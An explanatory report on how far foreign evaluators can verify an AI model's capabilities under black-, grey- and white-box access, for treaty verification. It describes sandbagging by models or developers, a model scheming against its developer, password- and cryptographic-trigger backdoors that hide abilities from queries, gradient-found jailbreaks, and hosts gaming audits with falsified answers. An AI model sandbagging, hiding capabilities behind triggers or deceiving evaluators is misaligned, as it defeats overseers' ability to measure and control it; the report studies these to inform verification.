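# What a Foreign Evaluator Can Conclude About an AI Model from Black-Box, Grey-Box and White-Box Access

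## What kinds of access can an evaluator be given?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and some let outside organisations test them too. Governments are particularly interested in dangerous abilities. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced US models can hack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

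Testing becomes harder when the model belongs to another country. Suppose one state wants to know whether a model built in another can find and exploit software flaws without human help. It may want to prepare its defences, or the two states may have an agreement that depends on the answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses one possible rule, under which developers would have to test how far a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely.

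The host, which is the state or company that holds the model, decides what access the foreign evaluator gets. It might let the evaluator type in questions and read the replies. It might also reveal some of the numbers the model computes while producing a reply, let the evaluator retrain the model, or hand over a complete copy.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights stay the same.

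After the last layer the model has one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these, called log-probabilities, would be about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. (A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn.) An ordinary user sees only the drawn tokens, and cannot tell whether a token had a probability of nearly 1 or only 0.1.

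Training sets the model's weights. The developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad, such as when the model assigns a low probability to the token that came next in the training text. For each weight, the gradient gives the amount the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

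Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, with a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers fine-tune models to make them helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator could instead fine-tune a model to remove the refusals or to bring out a skill that the model rarely shows.

### The levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from security and software testing, added two of their own, and defined all five for AI systems:

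- Black-box access: the evaluator designs inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the evaluator also sees some internal information, such as token probabilities or selected activations. There are many shades of grey.
- De facto white-box access: the evaluator can run any analysis on the model, fine-tuning included, but only through an interface that prevents it from copying the weights.
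- White-box access: the evaluator has full use of the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box information: the evaluator learns how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, from sources such as documentation, source code, training data and internal test results.

Each level permits different techniques. The table condenses a longer one by Casper and colleagues.

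| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks using gradients or altering activations | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study of the model's internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
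| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of training data, methods and code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

An "attack" here is an input, or a change to the model's internal state, that makes the model do something its developer tried to prevent. An evaluator with gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to comply. An evaluator without them has to search by trial and error, or develop an attack on a different model whose weights are public and test whether it also works on the closed one. The grey-box column describes an evaluator who sees only probabilities. One who also sees activations can do some of the things listed in the table only under the levels to the right.

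Outside-the-box information is separate from the scale formed by the other four kinds of access. An evaluator could have every weight and know nothing about the training data, or read all the documentation and never run the model. Access to the model and information about it do help each other, though. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months of testing. An evaluator with the developer's code and settings can skip most of that work.

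In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) partly dispute the above conclusion that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. They recommend it as the minimum and see three advantages in it: auditors can apply one standard test to many systems, the developer keeps its methods secret, and the evidence is clearly attributable to the system itself. They accept that queries alone will sometimes be insufficient. Their case study is a New York City law on automated hiring tools, where the question is how a system treats the people it assesses. A state worried about hacking wants to know the most that a model could do in skilled hands, which is much harder to settle from a sample of its behaviour. Clear attribution also depends on knowing which system produced the answers, which a foreign evaluator may not know.

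### Differences within black-box access

Black-box access can differ greatly from one evaluator to another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several things a host can add to it without revealing any internal numbers.

A host can give the evaluator a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version declines to write an attack on a piece of software, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have written one. The host can also let the evaluator switch off the model's safety filters, which are separate programs that block certain inputs and outputs. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator who can read the raw reasoning has a better chance of telling whether the model refused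 or was unable to do the task.

A low cap on queries can also hide an ability that a patient attacker would find, because a model that succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts will probably show no success in fifty. The public version of a model counts as black-box access, but it is a poor form of it because of its refusals, filters and usage caps. The host may also supply checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

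### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into three dimensions, which are model access, information about the model, and time. The information covers training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, an evaluator can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones, build the software tools that a model needs for a difficult task, or repeat a test that went wrong.

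The three dimensions combine into access levels AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, checkpoints, visible reasoning and filters that can be switched off | Adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Adds all activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning with a loss of the evaluator's choosing |
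| Information | System prompt, topics covered in or excluded from training, brief statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | Adds tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, and the methods of internal tests | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

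Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code of Practice: "best practice" for AL1, "the state of the art" for AL2 and "more innovative" methods for AL3. They acknowledge that the text can be read in other ways. Even AL1 gives an evaluator more access than a public interface does.

A host may give an evaluator extensive access of one kind and little of another, and the extensive access only partly makes up for the gap. Log-probabilities save some time because they give steadier estimates from fewer runs, but a team with only five days can still make little use of a long set of documents. Some problems are also very hard to find by querying the model, however much information the host shares about it. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, which is very hard to find this way even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

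Researchers use the names of the access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues allow fine-tuning only at the de facto white-box level and above. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of a model's actions but cannot see its internals. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous until the two sides list the permitted operations. From here on, this report uses Casper and colleagues' terms and counts fine-tuning as white-box or de facto white-box access.

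### When the evaluator is foreign

These schemes mostly concern companies that invite auditors in. When the host and evaluator are states, especially rival ones, the host may want to mislead the evaluator, and the evaluator may want to steal from the host.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use sets to describe the commercial version of this problem. P_H is the information the host wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator requires from the host. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with the information the host requires, R_H.

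Both overlaps occur in a test of hacking ability. The host wants to protect the model's weights, design, training methods and safeguard details, all of which would help the evaluator. The evaluator wants to protect its test tasks, which could include software flaws that its government knows about but has never published. Yet the host needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the test. A host that runs the model on its own servers can record every query.

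A host that knows the test can also prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which sold cars with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the emission controls properly only under test conditions. An AI host would not need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when the tests take place and controls the system throughout. A state might want its model to look weaker than it is, to escape restrictions, or stronger, to impress a rival.

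Deeper access to the model makes some of this cheating harder but does not remove the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) grades audits of AI companies on four levels of assurance. A third-level audit includes white-box access to all of a company's models, monitoring over several years and the authority to examine any area of concern. It should expose most concealment, but extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems, could still defeat it. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect that, when the stakes are very high, a party who believes the company will exploit every opportunity to deceive would refuse to rely on such an audit. The fourth level is meant to withstand even determined and well-funded cheating, and to give "treaty-grade" confirmation of the risks a company poses. Its measures include tamper-evident logs, unannounced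 inspections and the destructive testing of hardware samples. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged this level infeasible, though possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon. A foreign evaluator should therefore be wary of much that an ordinary auditor takes on trust. At the first level (AL1), for instance, the information about internal tests consists of the developer's own assertions.

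The host's fear of theft has a long history in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring under any deal must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a large military advantage. Often no level of monitoring meets both requirements. On their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the findings in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and this obstruction kept the inspections from reassuring anyone.

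In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to the United States and China. His example is monitoring the computing power used for training, where an inspector checking one declared training run might also learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips and which facilities serve its national security agencies. Testing a model carries a further risk, because an evaluator who receives the weights can leave with a working copy of the model, not just knowledge of it, as a missile inspector would. An interface that keeps the weights on the host's servers reduces that danger, but an evaluator who fine-tunes the model or probes its filters still learns which harmful abilities it has and how to get round its safeguards. The host can always refuse access, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that inspections may depend on the permission of the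 states under suspicion.

The host could also submit one model for testing and use another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a commercial provider might recognise test queries and treat them differently, or mix the answers of two models to make the substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) gives a method for detecting such substitution, but the auditor must have the weights of the genuine model, which a foreign evaluator with black-box access does not have. Everything that follows assumes that the model tested is the one in use, an assumption that needs to be verified separately.

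## When does a test result set a floor on capability, and when a ceiling?

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice server. If the model gets in, the evaluator knows that it can do at least that much. If the model fails, the evaluator knows much less, because a better prompt, an extra tool or another hundred attempts might have changed the result.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to plan or to split a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, using scaffolding to guide it through many steps, and having copies of it criticise one another's work. Evaluators with the necessary access can also fine-tune the model.

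Let e stand for one complete method of elicitation, including the prompt, the tools, any fine-tuning and the inference budget, and let s(e) be the model's success rate on a task under that method. The model's capability on the task is then its best success rate over all feasible methods:

C = max s(e), over all feasible e

A model's capability on a task, C, is the highest success rate that any feasible method can get from it. If the model succeeds 30% of the time with one prompt, C is at least 30%, so the result sets a floor. If it never succeeds with that prompt, C could still be anything from 0 to 100%. To set a ceiling, the evaluator would need to know that every other feasible method also fails, including methods nobody has tried.

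A test result also has to meet conditions to set a floor, but these are easier to check than the conditions for a ceiling. The model must not have seen the answer in training, and no person or second model can be helping it behind the interface, which a host might arrange to look strong. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that a success conclusively establishes an ability, but add that it is unclear how far that ability carries over to other settings. For example, a model that finds flaws in small practice programs may not find them in a power company's network.

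Floors are also easier to establish. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that evaluators need a large sample only to estimate average performance. An evaluator looking for the most a model can do may run a few long, realistic tasks and step in by hand when a refusal or a broken connection stops the model for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### What a run of failures shows

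Failures do carry some information about the method that produced them. Assume that every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 5.8%. If it fails all 300, the limit is about 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

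Even if the success rate is limited to 1% per attempt, an attacker who can try many times can still be likely to succeed. With a 1% chance each time, the chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts is 95%. Hackers can often see immediately whether an attempt has worked, so they may not need a high success rate.

Both limits hold only for the prompt, toolset and budget that the evaluator used. Under another prompt, p has a different value, which the 300 failures do not limit. If the evaluator tried 300 different tasks once each, the 1% limit applies to the average success rate over the pool from which it drew them at random. The model might still succeed every time on some rare kind of task, and the limit does not carry over to real attacks, because they are not drawn from that pool.

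### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between C and the best result anyone has obtained so far. It can never be negative, and nobody can measure it directly because C is unknown. It becomes visible only when someone finds a better method. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one benchmark. New scaffolding raised its score to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

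Evaluators also have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They can keep trying until new methods stop helping, but they may only have run out of ideas. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about a test configuration. For example, "this model cannot write a working exploit" should read "this model did not write a working exploit with these prompts, these tools and this budget".

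### What turns a failure into a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability as long as they rely on observed behaviour. In an earlier paper, they argued that developers should openly state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. An evaluator who concludes from a failed test that a model cannot do a task is relying mainly on four assumptions.

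A test result sets a ceiling only if the evaluator tried at least as hard, and as skilfully, as the people who might use the model. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle for misuse, if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model or access to a version without refusals. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a later essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more optimistic. It compares the labour and skills of the two sides. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model and is probably more skilled, so if the team cannot get the model to do something, the terrorists probably cannot either.

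The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett and Thiergart deny that anyone can bound C over all feasible methods, while Redwood Research bounds it over the methods open to a particular group of people. This narrower ceiling is often enough for a company worried about criminals. It is much less useful to a foreign evaluator, who is often worried about the host state. The host has the weights and the engineers who built the model, and may have far more computing power and better training examples than the evaluator. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, note that a state might hold a secret database of software flaws, and that a model fine-tuned on it could outperform any model an outside evaluator managed to produce.

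The model must also not have held back. Failing a test on purpose is called sandbagging, and either the developer or the model itself may be responsible. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging by the model itself hypothetical and thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement does not extend to later models or to a host that trains its model to fail.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalises the problem by asking which inputs a model can tell apart. In a test that pairs a program containing a security flaw with one that has none, a model that cannot tell them apart must give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. A model that can tell them apart can still answer as if it could not. Correct answers to both therefore show that the model can distinguish the programs, but wrong answers do not show that it can't. Mahran proves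 that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, and concludes that anyone arguing from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating. However, telling inputs apart is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task, and the theory leaves open whether a given model could work out such an imitation.

The third assumption is that the test tasks represent the real danger. Evaluators cannot ask a model to attack a real power grid, so they use safer substitutes called proxy tasks. They may also overlook a route to harm, for example because governments keep some methods of attack secret. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model trained on unusual data, such as genetic sequences, might identify threats that no person would think to test for.

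Finally, elicitation must not improve much before the next test. Redwood Research suggests treating a ceiling as valid for a short period and testing again as prompting, scaffolding and training methods advance. This works if the weights stay on secure servers, since the developer can then withdraw a model that has become dangerous. A foreign evaluator would need the host to grant access for each new test, and could not withdraw the model itself.

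### How evaluators argue for a ceiling in practice

When deciding whether to release a model, developers often rely on an inability argument, the argument that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even with every safeguard removed. It is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Goemans and colleagues set out such an argument for hacking. They start with the easiest ways the model could cause unacceptable harm, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. Their example is a technically trained person with no security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. As proxy tasks, they choose "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. If the model does not raise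 the non-expert's score to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, a threshold set by testing people, the argument holds for this route to harm. The safety case must also include evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the evaluators elicited the model properly.

The proxy should be easier than the dangerous task, or a necessary part of it, because a model that fails a harder proxy may still be able to do the dangerous task. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a series of tasks of increasing difficulty, so that evaluators can measure the margin of safety between the hardest task the model can do and the one they fear. If a model cannot find a known flaw when told which file contains it, better scaffolding is unlikely to enable it to hack independently within a month. Evaluators therefore don't need to know the exact size of the elicitation gap, provided it is smaller than the margin.

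Inability arguments work best for weak models and worst for the most advanced ones, which rival states would most want to check. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, falls far short of the dangerous abilities. But according to *Safety Cases*, a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of them already.

### A ceiling under attack

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company, almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, which is a basic grasp of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly on proxy tasks for these abilities.

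Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged both steps in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked on the case for about a day a week over three months, mostly from public documents.

The reviewers challenged the first step with cases in which severe harm had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both failures resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Although both cases were accidents and DeepMind's text was mainly about scheming, its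 headline claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, and a model with broad permissions could cause a similar failure without hiding anything. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the same objection to this type of argument and, in a worked example, repairs the argument by treating each route to harm separately and adding controls.

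The attack on the second step applies to test results in general. The reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave no figures, but invented ones show the reasoning. Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 99% of the time, and a model with the ability fails 50% of the time, because the evaluators elicited it badly or because it holds back. A failure is then only about twice as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it. An evaluator who began with even odds should be about 66% confident after one failure that the model lacks the ability. More failures under the same method add little evidence, because the same weakness in elicitation could explain them all.

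The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The stealth tests mainly examined the model without the tools and other software it would be used with inside the company. DeepMind had already conceded several of these points, including that its tests might be too hard or too specific and that it had few human scores for comparison. It expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months.

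The reviewers judged the case by the standard for approving a model, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or published it as research. They praised its clarity but found its evidence for a ceiling weak, even though DeepMind had built the model, held the weights and could test it however it liked. A foreign evaluator with less access would start from a worse position.

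### Confidence and access are different scales

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade confidence in an audit's conclusions. They are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which grade access. The levels do not match. For example, AAL-1 includes logits, while AL1 does not include even log-probabilities.

| Level | Duration | What could still make the conclusion wrong | Rough cost |
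|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
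| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An assurance level depends on more than access to a model. An evaluator who received a full copy of one model for three weeks would have white-box access but could still know nothing about a stronger model that the company had not shared. AAL-2 also requires auditors to interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. The highest levels cover the company's computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year.

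The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation through an interface found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This result applies only to the conditions tested, so it doesn't set a ceiling. Higher levels mainly remove doubts about negligence and deception. They also give auditors more time and deeper access for elicitation, but even an AAL-4 audit cannot use techniques that haven't been invented yet. Setting a floor takes much less evidence. If a model breaks into a test network during a three-week audit, and the auditors can rule out outside help, a longer audit would add little to the finding that the model can do this.

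### Which treaty questions need a ceiling?

Some agreements would need only floors. Two states might promise to tighten security as soon as either has a model that can carry out a network attack without human help. One documented success would show that a model had crossed this threshold, and even an evaluator with black-box access might obtain it. A host that wants to prove its strength also needs only a floor, and has good reason to help the evaluator find it. A state preparing its defences can use a floor too, because it must at least be ready for whatever the model has already done, though it cannot tell from the floor how much more it should prepare for.

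Verifying an agreement that caps capability requires a ceiling, because the evaluator has to show that the rival's model is still below the cap. All four assumptions have to hold against the host, which is the most capable user of its own model. Showing that the rival's model is weaker than one's own is just as hard, because it also requires a ceiling on the rival's model. If the evaluator finds no evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, concluding that it hasn't also requires a ceiling. The evaluator can honestly report only that it hasn't seen the model cross the threshold, and a treaty that treats this as a "no" rewards the host for hiding what its model can do.

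Baker, Kulp and colleagues discuss a rule under which developers test, before release, whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction. A floor is enough to show that it can, but clearing the model for release requires a ceiling. That ceiling need only cover the help that members of the public could get from the model, and a well-equipped evaluator may be able to get more than they could, as long as the weights do not leak.

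Negotiators could make the ceiling easier to defend by setting the red line at a simpler task than the one they fear. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines an inability argument that sets red lines and gives evidence that the system has crossed none of them. A treaty could set its red lines low enough to leave a margin, so that success on the simpler task would trigger the agreement early. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if a test catches the simpler ability before the feared one appears, and that the two might appear together or between one test and the next. A low red line also restricts models that pose no danger, and the state with the more advanced program would bear most of that burden.

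## Can queries alone rule a capability out?

Verifying a treaty that caps capability requires an upper bound on what a model can do. A host would prefer to give only black-box access, because it reveals the least, but Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot establish that bound. In general, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a system unless the auditor also makes assumptions about it.

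Queries can miss a capability partly because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of them, so they choose the prompts they expect to matter, and the result depends on those expectations. Prompts that people write, and many that software finds by trial and error, read like ordinary language. But some of the strongest attacks on language models are strings of gibberish that researchers found using gradients. An evaluator who has only queries is very unlikely to find such a string.

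Black-box access also prevents the evaluator from studying the parts of a system separately. A commercial system may include a model, an input filter and an output filter. If an evaluator asks for a working exploit and gets a refusal, any of the three could be responsible. A host can agree to switch the filters off, but an evaluator with only queries has to trust that it has done so.

### When the host knows the test

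Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Meta did something similar with its Ad Library, a public database of the adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Carrier Management (2025) reported from internal documents that Meta knew Japanese regulators were searching the library as a simple test of how well it tackled scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts that came up. This made Meta look compliant without the cost of checking adverts systematically.

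Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number of answers a provider must falsify to pass an audit. In their example, an auditor compares how often a model approves members of two groups, and fails the model if the gap exceeds a threshold. The minimum is the excess over the threshold multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups and a gap one percentage point too wide, that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers. Similar arithmetic applies to a cap on capability. If a treaty allowed a model to solve 5% of 400 hacking tasks and the model could solve 7%, the host would have to replace only eight correct answers with wrong ones.

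An auditor can try to catch this with canaries, which are test questions for which it already knows the model's true answer, perhaps from the provider's public service. If the provider falsifies m of n answers and cannot recognise the k canaries among them, the chance that it falsifies at least one canary is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

With two false answers in 400 and 50 canaries, the chance that the provider falsifies a canary is only 22%. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the test questions in a much larger set. The provider answers the whole set, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to collect the answers it wants without revealing which ones they are. To be confident of passing, the provider has to falsify many more answers, which makes it more likely to falsify a canary.

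This method would help less against a host hiding a model's ability to hack. The host could give weak answers to every hacking question in the larger set without knowing which ones the evaluator had chosen. Good canaries would also be scarce, because the public version of a model may refuse the questions the evaluator wants to check.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well an auditor can detect substituted answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that each took five numbers as input and gave one of two answers, and simulated a developer who sometimes reports a classifier's answer to a different input. The auditor was a neural network trained to tell honest answers from substituted ones. Given only the classifiers' final answers, it did no better than chance, even with 1,400 queries per classifier, and making the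 network larger did not help. It did better when it had access to some of the classifiers' internal numbers. These results may not carry over to language models, whose long replies could reveal more than a choice between two answers.

### How many queries does it take to find a rare trigger?

Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies models that behave differently only on a rare set of inputs, called triggers. A trigger can arise by accident. A self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads may have a fault that appears only in snow, and an owner in a snowy region will meet it on nearly every trip. A host could also train a trigger into a model deliberately.

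The theory uses four quantities:

- ε is the probability that a test query is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger.
- m is the number of queries the evaluator makes.
- L is the difference between the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, with harm measured from 0 to 1.

On every input that is not a trigger, the model gives exactly the same output as a safe model. If the evaluator draws queries at random, the chance that at least one of them is a trigger is

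1 − (1 − ε)^m ≈ 1 − e^(−mε)

Suppose ε is one in a million and the evaluator makes 100,000 queries. Then mε is 0.1, and the chance of finding a trigger is about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs ln(20)/ε queries, or about 3 million.

| Share of test queries that are triggers (ε) | Chance of meeting one in 100,000 queries | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | About 3,000 |
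| 1 in a million | 9.5% | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | About 3 billion |

Srivastava proves separate results for evaluators who query at random, for those who adapt, and for those with limited computing power.

The result for random queries concerns the model's deployment risk, which is the average harm it does in real use. Compare a safe model with one that has a trigger. Their risks differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is wrong by at least δL/2. If none of the queries is a trigger, the two models give identical answers, and the evaluator has at best an even chance of choosing the right side. For at least one of the two models, therefore,

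expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

In the example with 100,000 queries, suppose half of all real inputs are triggers, which cause the maximum harm, and other inputs cause none. The true risk is then either 0 or 0.5, and the evaluator's expected error is at least 0.11.

Evaluators can also adapt, choosing each query in the light of earlier answers. To show that this need not help, Srivastava uses a hash function, which assigns each input a number that looks random, to scatter the triggers over all possible inputs. Every new query then has the same chance of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has already learned. The chance of meeting one in m queries is at most mε, or 10% in the example. The expected error that follows from this is small, however:

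expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.0000002. Triggers scattered this way are as rare in real use as in testing, so the adaptive result alone shows only that an evaluator can miss a very small risk.

The strongest result requires a trigger that is rare in testing but common in real use, and Srivastava constructs one with a trapdoor one-way function. This function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. Each input to the model has two parts and is a trigger if the function turns the second part into the first. Anyone who holds the key can construct triggers, so every input in real use can be one (δ = 1). If each part is n bits long, a random query is a trigger with probability 2^(−n), and an evaluator with realistic computing power can hardly do better than guessing.

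This result depends on the existence of trapdoor one-way functions, which cryptographers commonly assume but have not proved. It also requires that the evaluator cannot compute the function in either direction. Otherwise the evaluator could pick any second part, compute the first part that matches it, and so construct a trigger without the key.

### From deployment risk to a hidden capability

Srivastava's theorems are about average harm, but a foreign evaluator wants to know the most that a model can do. To apply the theorems to that question, suppose the "safe" model hacks poorly, and the "unsafe" model gives exactly the same answers unless its input contains a trigger, in which case it hacks well. Entering the trigger is a feasible method of elicitation for anyone who knows it, so the second model's capability, C, is high however rare the trigger is.

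The adaptive result's error bound is tiny because scattered triggers seldom come up in real use, but a host that knows a trigger can use it every time. So for a hidden capability, the important number is the evaluator's chance of finding a trigger, which is still at most mε.

The host could hide a capability from queries with a simple password. Suppose a model hacks well only if the prompt contains a particular string of 20 random letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10^35 such strings, so an evaluator who tried a billion of them would have roughly a one in 10^27 chance of finding the right one. This estimate follows from counting, without any cryptographic assumption, but it holds only if the model gives no hint when a guess is close and behaves like a poor hacker on every other input.

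Srivastava also offers a result for white-box access, in which the evaluator uses a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the input is a trigger. Let α_0 be the share of ordinary inputs that the probe classifies correctly and α_1 the share of triggers. The probe's quality is then γ = α_0 + α_1 − 1. The theorem states that the evaluator can estimate the deployment risk to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, by using

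(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use and the same number from testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 samples of each. The formula does not contain ε, so rare triggers seem to stop being a problem.

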